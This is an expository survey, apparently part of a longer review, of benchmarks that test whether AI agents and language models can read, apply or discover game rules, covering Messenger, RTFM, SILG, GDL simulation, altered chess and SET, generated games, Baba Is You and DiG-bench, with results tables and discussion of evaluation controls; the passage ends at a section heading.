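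To prevent this, Hanjie and colleagues designed the training games so that the mage, the sword and the orb always appear together, as do the dog, the bird and the fish. In these *single-combination* games, the word "mage" occurs exactly as often with the sword's symbol as with the mage's, so the agent can find out which is which only by acting. If, according to the manual, the mage has the message, and the agent receives the message by walking into a symbol, that symbol must be the mage. The other six entities appear in varying combinations, in *multi-combination* games. Only 4 of the 44 training games are single-combination, so Hanjie and colleagues oversampled them to make up a quarter of episodes.

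In a test of this design, an agent that relied on counting won 85% of the multi-combination training games in the middle stage and 22% of the single-combination ones.

### EMMA's attention

Hanjie and colleagues' own agent, EMMA, looks for a description of each symbol on the grid separately. BERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed, turns the words of each sentence into vectors. EMMA learns to combine them into a *key* $k_i$, which mostly reflects the name in sentence $i$, and a *value* $v_i$, which mostly reflects the role. Each symbol $e$ has a learned *query* $q_e$, and EMMA represents the symbol by

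$$x_e = \sum_i \gamma_i v_i,\qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\exp(q_e\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_e\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1, and they are largest for the sentences whose keys best match the query. If the scores $q_e\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ for three sentences are 4, 1 and 0, the weights are about 94%, 5% and 2%, so nearly everything comes from the best match.

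EMMA then puts $x_e$ on the grid in place of the symbol. The part of the network that chooses moves receives something like "enemy here, message there", so it can treat a dog and a ship alike when they have the same role. This is why EMMA can handle an entity in a role that the entity never had in training. The network also receives the last three states of the grid, so it can detect whether something is approaching.

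### Results by stage

Messenger has three stages. In stage 1, three entities stand still near the agent, which only has to touch the right one. In stage 2, the entities can move, and the agent has to fetch the message and deliver it to the goal. Every training game has one entity that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stands still, but a test game may have any mixture, such as three that chase. Stage 3 adds two enemies that look identical to the message and the goal. The agent can tell them from the real ones only by matching a phrase in the manual, such as "the fleeing mage", to the way each entity moves. The manual also includes a sentence the agent doesn't need.

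The table gives the percentage of games won. "Told the mapping" is a version of EMMA that receives the correct sentence for every entity.

| Player | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, test | Stage 3, training | Stage 3, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 98 | 2.5 | 94 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Word counting | 84 | 66 | 69 | 41 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 88 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 22 | 10 |
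| Told the mapping | 97 | 97 | 96 | 87 | 85 | 80 |

The txt2π results show why a held-out set is necessary. The model won 94% of its stage 2 training games but 0.3% of the test games, below the 2.1% that random moves achieve. It had learned which entity was usually the goal, and this habit hurt its performance in the test games.

In stage 3, EMMA won 10% of test games, and no other agent without the mapping from sentences to entities did better. The version that was given the mapping won 80%, so the main difficulty is working out which sentence describes which copy, rather than dodging five moving entities. Expert human players won 98%, 98% and 84% of games in the three stages, but they saw the first two letters of each entity's name, so they did not have to learn which name went with which entity.

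### Checking that the agent uses the text

A good test score could still come from a shortcut, so researchers also alter the text and see how the score changes. Hanjie and colleagues did this with EMMA on stage 2 test games, where it normally won 85%. When the text used synonyms EMMA had never seen, it won 75%, compared with 8.5% for the word-counting agent. When the text included an extra sentence about an entity that wasn't in the game, EMMA won 78%.

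Deleting a random sentence from the manual lowered EMMA's score to 33%. This confirms that EMMA depends on the text, but also shows that it mostly failed to infer the missing role. A stage 2 manual has one sentence for each role, so a reader who knows the enemy and the goal can conclude by elimination that the remaining entity is the message. EMMA also did worse when some sentences were negative, such as "the mage is not the message", which call for the same elimination. It then averaged 59%, with very large differences between runs.

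The order of the sentences can also reveal the answer. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) trained txt2π for 100 million steps on an easier version of RTFM with a single monster. It won 99% of games when the sentences always came in the same order and 68% when they were shuffled. When the language was also more varied, it won 50%, the same as guessing between two items.

### SILG: one interface for five environments

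An agent whose architecture was built for one game may do well there for reasons that have little to do with reading in general. *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021) puts five environments behind one programming interface: RTFM, Messenger, the dungeon game NetHack, ALFWorld's household chores, and a simplified version of Touchdown, in which the agent follows directions through city streets. Only RTFM and Messenger test new rules, while the others vary the layout or the instructions.

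SILG uses a single network architecture for all five of its environments but trains it separately in each, so it doesn't measure transfer from one game to another. On the easiest stage of RTFM, the best variant of the network won 99% of games with unseen rules, compared with 83% for the original txt2π. On the easiest stage of Messenger, the basic network won no games and the best variant won 31%, compared with 85% for EMMA.

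Techniques designed for one environment brought little improvement when added to the shared network and tried in the others, except for a memory of earlier steps, which helped nearly everywhere. EMMA's kind of attention reduced overfitting in Messenger, but in most of the other environments it made the network worse at learning even the training games. It represents an entity only by the text's description of it, and in most games the text leaves things out. This is a reason for caution about EMMA's 85%, since part of it reflects how well the network suits a manual with one sentence per entity.

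### What later agents have scored

Later work on Messenger mostly uses a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the next observation and reward, so that the agent can practise on imagined games. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World with Language*, reported that their agent, Dynalang, made progress on stage 3 where others had failed, but they measured this on the training games. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang from its published code and ran it on the test games, where it won at most about 4% in any stage. They suspect that Dynalang has no explicit way of linking a sentence to an entity.

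Their own agent, LED-WM, combines a world model with attention like EMMA's. It also calculates a number for each entity's direction of movement, from 1 if the entity is heading straight away from the agent to −1 if it is heading straight towards it, so the words "fleeing" and "chasing" each correspond clearly to a value. In *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, CRL, with a penalty that discourages its representation of an entity from depending on which entity it is. The agent therefore cannot easily learn that a dog, for example, is always the goal. The table compares win rates on test games.

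| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA (2021) | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| CRL (2023) | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| LED-WM (2025) | 100 | 52 | 35 |
| Human experts | 98 | 98 | 84 |

Nguyen and Lee's comparison lists EMMA's win rates as 88%, 95% and 22%, but Hanjie and colleagues reported those figures for training games. With the test figures, EMMA is still ahead in stage 2. The comparison is not exact, since Nguyen and Lee stop stage 2 and 3 episodes after 32 steps, while Hanjie and colleagues allowed 64 and 128 respectively.

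Nguyen and Lee also ran LED-WM on a version of stage 2 whose test games keep the movement pattern of the training games. It won 97% of these games, compared with 52% when the pattern could change. Both sets have new role assignments, so most of this drop probably comes from the new combinations of movement. An agent can therefore read a new role correctly and still play badly because it has never practised the movement the game requires. *Language-Guided World Models* (2024) makes finer distinctions in its Messenger-WM benchmark, which tests new groups of entities separately from new attributes, such as a mage that stands still for the first time.

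HRLLI, a recent agent from Zhang and colleagues, splits the RTFM document into sentences and every ten steps selects the one that seems most relevant. With two monsters and simple sentences, it won 60% of games, or 55% when the sentences were shuffled. With more varied language, it won about 30%. An earlier agent with a world model, Reader, fell from 50% to 24% with the varied language, and txt2π won 24% throughout, even after 100 million steps. Guessing wins about 24% of games, so HRLLI did only slightly better than chance on the varied language. A search program with access to the game's true simulator won 83%. Zhang and colleagues trained HRLLI for only a million steps, and without the curriculum that txt2π had needed in 2019, so these results reflect the difficulty of learning to read by trial and error more than the best possible score.

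### Language models and the same games

A pretrained language model doesn't have to learn English from rewards. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on six games, including stages 1 and 2 of Messenger, using only prompts. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87% to 90% of the human score in stage 1 and 93% to 97% in stage 2. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 62% in stage 1 and 46% in stage 2, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored about 12% in both.

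These figures are not comparable with EMMA's. The models read a description of the grid in words, so they had to match synonyms but not work out what an arbitrary symbol stood for. Wu and colleagues also added the objective to the manual, along with advice to identify the goal objects before approaching them. As with ALFWorld's unseen rooms, the split between training and test games matters little for models that never trained on the game.

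A language model can also turn written rules into a program. Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, asked models to write code that simulates a simplified RTFM, and let a search algorithm plan with that code. They tested each draft against recorded games and sent the errors back to the model. With 50 calls, GPT-4 Turbo produced a program that predicted every recorded step correctly, and the planner played as well as it did with the real game. With 10 calls, its program was 71% accurate, and the planner got only 31% of the way from random play to that level. Llama 3's program was 58% accurate, and the planner did no better with it than random moves. A program that misses one rule, such as the one that decides when the player has won, can be useless for planning.

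In this version, the monsters stood still and the manual was the same in every episode. The version therefore tests whether a model can formalise one set of rules, using recorded games for correction, rather than whether it can read a new set each time.

The two benchmarks clearly still distinguish between agents that start without any language, which remain far behind humans on Messenger's stage 3 and on RTFM with two monsters and varied sentences. Messenger's first two stages may no longer do so for large language models, because GPT-4 left little room for improvement on them in 2023 and the models of 2026 are much stronger. Stage 3 might be more informative, because the model would have to combine the manual with several steps of observed movement, but Wu and colleagues did not run it.

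### What the manuals leave out

These manuals are much easier to use than most written rules. In the easiest stages, which SILG uses, the text averages about 30 words, roughly a thousandth of the length of the Civilization manual. Apart from typing errors, the text is accurate, so an agent never has to check it against what it observes. It also includes every fact that changes between games. The rules it omits, such as carrying one item at a time in RTFM, are the same in every game, so a trained agent has already learned them.

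Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, which has a less complete manual. The manual does not mention how much wood a crafting table needs or how much stone a furnace needs, so the agent has to find out by trying. The two GPT-4 versions scored 26% and 32% of the human level. Crafter is also much longer and more complicated than Messenger, so the missing facts may account for only part of the difference in scores.

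A more serious limit is that the rules are new only in a narrow sense. Every RTFM document assigns monsters to teams or lists which modifiers beat which elements. Every Messenger description gives an entity a role, and usually a movement. The agent practises with rules of this form thousands of times in training, and a test game changes the pairings. A rule that the cottage chest opens only for a player without the key would not fit into either manual, because neither game has sentences about what the player must not be carrying. The rules of an altered board game, or of a puzzle that normally hides its rules, can differ much more from what the agent has practised.

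In one experiment, Hanjie and colleagues added two objects to stage 2 that the manual did not mention, a trap that took away a point and gold that added one. EMMA learned to handle them much faster than an agent without earlier training, but it still needed up to a million more steps of play.

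## What happens when the rules of a board game are changed or newly invented?

Programs could play unfamiliar board games long before language models existed. In *general game playing*, a program receives the formal rules of a game shortly before play begins and must play without human help. A group at Stanford University proposed the idea, and annual competitions began in 2005. Researchers who test language models usually write the rules in English instead, and either alter a game the model knows or invent one.

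### Rules as code

The competitions used the Game Description Language, or GDL. A GDL file, as Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, explain, is a list of facts and of rules for deriving more facts. These are some of the lines for noughts and crosses, where `b` marks an empty cell:

```
(role xplayer)
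(role oplayer)
(init (cell 1 1 b))
(init (control xplayer))

(<= (legal ?player (mark ?m ?n))
    (true (cell ?m ?n b))
    (true (control ?player)))

(<= (next (cell ?m ?n x))
    (does xplayer (mark ?m ?n)))

(<= (column ?n ?s)
    (true (cell 1 ?n ?s))
    (true (cell 2 ?n ?s))
    (true (cell 3 ?n ?s)))
```

The arrow means "if", and words with a question mark are variables. The first rule lets a player mark an empty cell on their turn. The second puts an x in the marked cell in the next state. The third applies when a column holds the same symbol in all three rows. Anything a program cannot derive counts as false, so the full file also needs a rule that carries earlier marks over to the next turn, or they would disappear after each move.

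These rules supply the legal moves, the next state and (in lines not shown) the final score, which is everything a program needs to simulate the game. Early competition programs searched the tree of possible moves and derived their own measures of a good position from the rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which then became the standard method. From the current position $s$, the program plays thousands of simulated games to the end and records how each move turned out. It chooses the next move to simulate by maximising

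$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations from $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number that tried $a$, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has averaged 0.6 over 60 tries and another 0.5 over 4 tries. With $C = 0.5$ their values are 0.74 and 1.04, so the program tries the neglected move next.

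Ludii, a later system from Maastricht University, describes games in larger units such as "a square board of side 3" or "a line of three". GDL has to build a board and its lines out of separate facts, so a Ludii description is much shorter, runs faster and is easier to alter. Its library holds more than a thousand games, many of them traditional. *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2024) uses language models to translate English rules into Ludii's language, with a parser that keeps the output grammatical.

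Luo and colleagues describe general game playing as reuse of a solving procedure, since the solver stays the same while the game changes. The rules are new to the program, but they are unambiguous and a simulator applies them without error. A win therefore shows that the program can search well in unfamiliar games, but shows very little about how well it can read.

### Language models as simulators

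Świechowski and colleagues gave four language models the GDL files for 35 games and asked them to act as the simulator. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. In the last column, unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "forest" replace names such as "cell", which leaves the logic unchanged.

| Model | State after one move | All legal moves | State after five moves | State after five moves, unrelated nouns |
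|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6 | 71.1 | 38.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 0.1 |

Models found it harder to list every legal move than to apply one, and in chess even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct list in only 15% of positions. Renaming with random strings of letters and digits hurt performance less than renaming with real words, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 64.3%, which suggests that part of the loss came from the words' ordinary meanings. Świechowski and colleagues call the loss from renaming mild. That is fair for the Gemini models but hard to accept for GPT-OSS 120B, which gave almost no correct answers after renaming.

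A model can read a strange rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In a trading game called Farmers, for example, the GDL file lacked a rule that common sense would supply: a player who buys a new kind of goods should lose the old kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when asked whether the file contained mistakes, but it applied the missing rule anyway when it had to simulate the game. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have followed.

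### Altered versions of familiar games

Changing a game's rules makes it easier to measure how much a model relies on the familiar ones, because the usual version serves as a baseline. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023; a different group from the one behind SmartPlay) compared 11 ordinary tasks with *counterfactual* versions, in which the reasoning stays the same but one assumption changes, such as doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10.

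One study swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked models whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. A player can normally begin by moving a knight to f3, but after the swap a knight can go to d3 instead. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing scores 50%. The study also used SET, a card game in which three cards form a set if, for each of four attributes, they are all the same or all different. In the altered version, exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number. The model saw two cards and had to find the third on the board. Every model was prompted to think step by step.

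| Model | Chess, usual start | Chess, swapped start | SET, usual rule | SET, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 37 | 7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 64 | 35 |
| PaLM 2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 62 | 13 |

In chess, GPT-4 is the most informative case because the other models were not far above chance even under the standard rules. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, its accuracy in judging openings fell almost to chance. To check that it had taken in the change, Wu and colleagues asked it where those pieces started, and it answered every question correctly. It could therefore state the new starting positions but failed to apply them when judging openings.

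An altered task may also be harder in itself. In ordinary SET, two cards determine the third. Under the altered rule, two different numbers would complete the set, so the model has more to check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty of the original task, and think that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had little time. This objection applies less to the chess result, because the pieces move exactly as before. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, so the scores do not clearly separate memory from reasoning.

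### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The closest newer evidence on chess comes from unusual positions under the normal rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were common in master games, a third came from playing ten random moves for each side, and a third had pieces placed at random on the board. The models received no list of legal moves and ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

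Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's figures are somewhat inflated because 14.4% of its answers were not valid chess notation and were counted as illegal. The rules were the same in all three groups, so a player who had fully mastered them should not break them more often in unfamiliar positions.

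Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. A moderate reasoning setting reduced GPT-5's average loss on the scattered positions by 65%, to 299, roughly the value of a knight. Its average loss on the common positions was 12. GPT-5 also wrote about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each scattered position, five times as many as for a common one. Reasoning reduced the absolute size of the gap between scattered and common positions, but the gap persisted in the models of 2025 and early 2026. The experiment did not change any rules.

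Results on smaller games are more favourable. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports tests on disguised noughts and crosses. One disguise only changed the markers and left out the name. In another, players took turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 until one of them held three that added up to 15. This is the same game, because the nine numbers can be arranged in a 3 × 3 square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The models often kept playing well. Sometimes they recognised the game, so they could have relied on memorised positions, but in one variant Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played almost perfectly while mentioning noughts and crosses in only a quarter of its reasoning. Even so, the smaller models made mistakes in plain noughts and crosses, and the strongest ones failed early in Connect Four.

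Disguising a game tests whether a model depends on familiar wording, but it doesn't change which moves are good, as reversing the winning condition would. The evidence that newer models adapt to altered board games is therefore encouraging but limited, and some of the best evidence on current models comes from newly invented games.

### Newly invented games

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* presents gg-bench, a benchmark made by heavily filtering 1,000 two-player games written by OpenAI's o1. Each game consists of an English rulebook, a program that runs it, and a description of the possible moves. The first filters removed games with too many possible actions, programs that crashed, and games that took GPT-4o-mini more than 100 moves or an hour and a half to finish.

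The last filter checked that a player could win. The researchers saved four versions of each RL agent during training and played each pair against each other. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and the losing version became the opponent for the language models. This left 126 games, in which the stronger version won 91% of the time on average. The selection reduced combat games from 31.1% of the collection to 9.4% and increased games about choosing or manipulating numbers from 20.3% to 36.7%. The benchmark is thus a sample of invented games that are easy to program and that an RL agent can learn, and these are not necessarily the strangest ones.

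Each model played 30 rounds of every game and received the rulebook, the current position and a list of valid moves on each turn.

| Model | Games won (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5 |
| o3-mini | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5 |
| o1 | 36.3 |

The last three models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, won more than three times as often. Most of the losses were ordinary defeats, with few invalid moves. In a game called Cross Over, in which each side tries to break through along a track, o1 made legal moves but did not think far enough ahead. It moved a piece to where the opponent could capture it, took a piece in return, and left its own end undefended. One of its pieces never moved.

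These results come from May 2025. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 generated betting games. A program assembled each game from parts such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at an opponent's card, then wrote its rulebook. In one game, each player holds three cards and the highest total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3. A model that bets on kings as it would in poker will overrate its hand.

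*Equilibrium* play, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, could be computed for 27 of the games. Against it, the five strongest models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative 99.1% of the time. The models' strengths on the 50 games almost perfectly predicted their ranking on ten new games. Current models can evidently read a new rulebook and play well by it, at least in short card games of this family. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close the models came to perfect play in them.

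The written rules of an invented game may not match its program, so a model can lose by following them. The gg-bench researchers checked ten games by hand and found all of them correct. Shadarevian and colleagues found that 12 of their rulebooks misstated when a hidden cost is deducted, but correcting the errors moved no model by more than one rank.

### Rules that the player rewrites

In Baba Is You, the rules are blocks of text on the board, and changing them is part of playing. *Baba Is AI* (2024) turns the game into a benchmark of small grid puzzles. In one, a wall blocks the way because three blocks spell "wall is stop". The agent has to push one block out of line, use the "wall" block to spell "wall is win", and then walk into a wall. In another, "wall is stop" is in a corner where the agent cannot break it. The agent has to replace "baba is you" with "key is you" and take control of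 a key on the other side of the wall.

*BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for language models, includes a text version with 40 puzzles. The model receives a list of the active rules and each object's position relative to the player. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) prints an example in which a column of wall separates the player from a ball, and touching the ball wins. The model replied that it needed to break "wall is stop", and moved left. This can work because three moves up would then push the word "wall" out of line, but going straight up would have pushed out "is" one move sooner.

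Understanding such a puzzle and solving it are separate abilities. When van Wetten and colleagues trained models further on the game, the models got better at analysing levels but not at solving them. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, did best of the six models they tested, so the result is more useful as an example of a kind of failure than as a measure of what current models can do.

### Misreading, forgetting and playing badly

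A model may lose a game because it misunderstood a rule, lost track of it during play, or understood it throughout but chose weak moves. The loss alone does not show which of these happened, so each needs a separate control.

The simplest way to test whether a model has misread the rules is to ask about them, as Wu and colleagues did. A model that answers wrongly has not taken in the rule, but one that answers correctly may still be unable to apply it, as GPT-4's chess result shows. A harder test requires the model to notice a violation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave six language models chess positions that break the rules, such as a board with two white kings, and told them to report anything illegal. Individual models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of these positions.

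The share of legal moves also helps show whether a model understands the rules, but it depends heavily on the harness. *Game Arena* (2026) gives no list of legal chess moves and no explanation of errors, and a model loses the game if its move is still illegal after three retries. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the model can ask for the list before it moves. In gg-bench, the list is always in the prompt, so a model can make only legal moves without understanding the rules of movement. The illegal-move rate therefore shows how well a model reads rules only when the model has to find the legal moves itself, and two rates are comparable only when the harness is the same.

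Researchers can test for forgetting by comparing the illegal-move rate early and late in a game, but a rise might also occur because late positions tend to be less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues showed each position separately, with no earlier play to forget, and illegal moves still became more common as the positions became stranger. A better control would give the model the same late position in a fresh prompt. If it then moves legally, the length of the game caused the illegal moves.

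In the GDL tests, small errors that accumulate over several moves may look like forgetting. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state exactly right 95.6% of the time after one move. If it made errors independently at that rate on each move, it would be right about 80% of the time after five moves, and the actual figure was 73.4%. For GPT-OSS 120B, the same rough calculation gives 34%, and the actual figure was 38.9%. Errors on single moves can therefore explain most of the decline.

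If a model follows the rules, playing it against an opponent of known strength reveals weak play. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) found that DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the rules of the board game Ludo less than 1% of the time but followed opposite strategies, so at least one was probably playing badly. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests language models against a random player, a player with simple hand-written preferences, and a tree search that runs up to 1,024 simulations per decision. These three reference players all face the same opponents from the same seats. A model that beats the random player but loses to the search can be placed roughly on a scale that stays the same when new models appear.

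The RL opponents in gg-bench provide no such common scale, because each game has its own opponent, the weaker of two agents trained on it. The benchmark also includes no questions about the rules, so a model that misread the winning condition would make legal moves, lose, and look like a poor strategist in the results.

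## Can an agent work out rules that nobody has told it?

Hidden-rule tests come without a rulebook, unlike nearly all the board games in the previous section. In Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, one player invents a secret rule about which cards the others may play, and they try to deduce it by playing cards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, uses Eleusis to test language models, treating each card as an experiment and the secret rule as a law of nature.

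Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues built 70 games around the same idea for *DiG-bench*, short for "discovery in games" (August 2026).

### How DiG-bench works

Experts wrote each game by hand. The player receives neither the rules nor the goal, only a short string of letters, digits and punctuation, usually on a single line. Each action is also a single character, and most games have fewer than ten. The rules are often odd. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Another uses the knights and knaves of logic puzzles, where knights tell the truth and knaves lie, but in this game the knaves tell the truth whenever knights outnumber them.

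A game has between one and sixteen levels, and a player wins by clearing all of them. Each level allows a limited number of steps. The player loses a life by running out of steps or by reaching certain states, which the player also has to discover. The game ends when no lives are left. Within these limits, extra steps do not lower the score, because Battleday and colleagues wanted to allow experiments that bring the player no closer to the goal.

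Many games also have a *creative mode*, a sandbox that the player can enter or leave by typing a slash. Its rules are the same as the main game's or similar, and steps taken there do not count towards the level's limit. The starting position is usually different, so the player can apply what they learn about the rules to the main game but cannot copy a winning sequence from the sandbox.

Battleday and colleagues used short strings so that poor visual perception would not be mistaken for a poor ability to discover rules. They rebuilt five of ARC-AGI-3's coloured-grid games as strings, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. They sorted the benchmark's 70 games into seven tiers by how hard models find them, and published three games from each tier, named P-1 to P-21. The other 49 are private, which protects them from contamination.

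### A play of game P-21

In one published play of P-21, the player discovers on level 2 that holding an object `n` and activating it with the action `.` builds a bridge. Level 3 has a barrier three characters wide, `vvv`, and the bridge is too short to cross it.

The player switches to creative mode to experiment and finds that standing on the symbol `~` triples the effect of an action, so an `n` activated there builds a bridge three times as long. Its earlier moves have made level 3 unwinnable, so when it returns to the main game it uses up its remaining steps, losing a life, to restart the level. This time it carries the `~` to the barrier, stands on it, activates the `n`, and crosses to the goal `g`.

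Besides learning what `~` does, the player had to suspect that the bridge could be longer, although nothing in the game indicated this, and then combine a new rule with an old one.

### Win rates in the plain setup

In Battleday and colleagues' plain setup, called the basic harness, the model is given the game's record and replies with one action at a time, without notes or the ability to run code. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, and Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, won one. The table shows the win rates listed in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

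| Model | All 70 games (%) | The 20 games in tiers 6 and 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.7 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.4 | 0 |

The gap between Opus 5 and the rest is large, given that several of these models came out within months of each other. When DiG-bench appeared, Clark (2026) pointed to the top models' 20% success rate on tier 7 in the newsletter *Import AI 469* and guessed that AI would match people on the benchmark by the middle of 2027.

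Progress since then has been fast. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on the 21 public games in the plain setup, three times at each of three reasoning settings. It won an average of 8.7 games at medium, 15.0 at high and 18.0 at maximum. Its training data end in April 2026, before the games were public, so it is unlikely to have seen them. Astra still struggled with the tier 7 games, winning 5 of 27 attempts across all settings, though it won 17 with Schema, Zeng and colleagues' own harness.

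### Finding a rule and using it

Losing a hidden-rule game does not by itself show why an agent failed. To find out whether the unknown rules were the obstacle, Battleday and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 70 games again, changing only the prompt. They added a short description in plain English of how the game worked and what counted as winning, without strategies or sequences of moves.

Gemini won 18 games without the description and 69 with it. In the one game it still lost, it cleared seven of the eight levels, up from two without the description. The model, games and harness were the same both times, so Gemini could plan and read the strings well enough to win 51 more games once it knew the rules. The 18 includes every game that Gemini won in at least one run. Averaging over runs, as the table does, gives about 12.

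This is strong evidence that the games mainly test discovery, but the control has limits. The description covered both the dynamics and the goal, so the result does not show which one Gemini had failed to find. Gemini also seemed to play worse as the record of a game grew longer. A player who knows the rules needs less exploration, and Gemini hardly used creative mode when it had the description, so part of the gap may come from the longer records of games played without it rather than from poor inference. Battleday and colleagues ran the control only with Gemini. Opus 5 would presumably use a written rule at least as well as Gemini did, but nobody has checked why it lost its 20 games.

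A short, accurate description of the rules was enough for a model that otherwise lost most of these games. A good score on the stated-rule tests in earlier sections is therefore little evidence of whether a model could have found the rules itself.

### People, and the trouble with single runs

For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on their first attempt. This shows that the games are fair, but it doesn't measure how well people do on average. Battleday and colleagues recruited players through their own networks, professors and puzzle-solving communities, and encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. Some plays lasted more than an hour.

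The "every game" result for people combines the best results of many players, so comparing it with Opus 5's 71%, which describes a single model, would be misleading. Combining the best result on each game across the eight models gives 57 of 70, and 9 of the 20 hardest. People are still ahead on this measure, but by less. People and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about the same number of steps, 49 and 46 on average, but this comparison includes only the levels that both cleared.

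Most of the model results come from a single run per game, so luck affects them considerably. In Zeng and colleagues' repeated runs at the medium setting, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 8.7 games, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, found similar instability in ARC-AGI-3 with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They took four plays that had failed on a level, restored the game and the model's conversation to an earlier point, and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level without help in 19 of the 40 continuations. One lost game is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot find the rule. Totals over 70 games are more reliable, but small differences between models in the lower half of the table may not mean much.

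### What makes an experiment informative

An experiment is informative when the rules that an agent is still considering predict different results for it. Suppose the agent is choosing between rules $R_1$ and $R_2$ and observes a result $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid o)}{P(R_2\mid o)}=\frac{P(o\mid R_1)}{P(o\mid R_2)}\times\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If both rules predict $o$ with certainty, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same. The agent may become more confident, but it has no new evidence about which rule is right. If $o$ is impossible under $R_1$, the fraction is 0 and the agent can discard $R_1$.

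Game P-3 of DiG-bench provides a small example. A hidden rule accepts some strings of the letters a, b, c and d and rejects others. The player can ask about any string for free, and then has to classify eight strings in a quiz, where each mistake costs a life. Zeng and colleagues describe a run by GPT-6 Astra, in their own harness, on level 3. The game had accepted "a" and rejected "b", "c", "d", "ab" and "ba". Astra guessed that an accepted string must start and end with a. A rival rule, that the string must contain more a's than b's, fits the same six answers. Astra then asked about three more strings:

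| String | "Starts and ends with a" predicts | "More a's than b's" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| aa | accepted | accepted |
| aba | accepted | accepted |
| ac | rejected | accepted |

The game accepted all three. The two rules gave different answers only for "ac", so a player who stopped after "aa" and "aba" would have had eight observations consistent with the wrong rule, the one about first and last letters. Astra switched to the counting rule, checked it on three more strings and got the whole quiz right. The rule about first and last letters would have given the wrong answer for three of the eight quiz strings: "dca", "bdcaaa" and "acd".

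### Tests that can only agree

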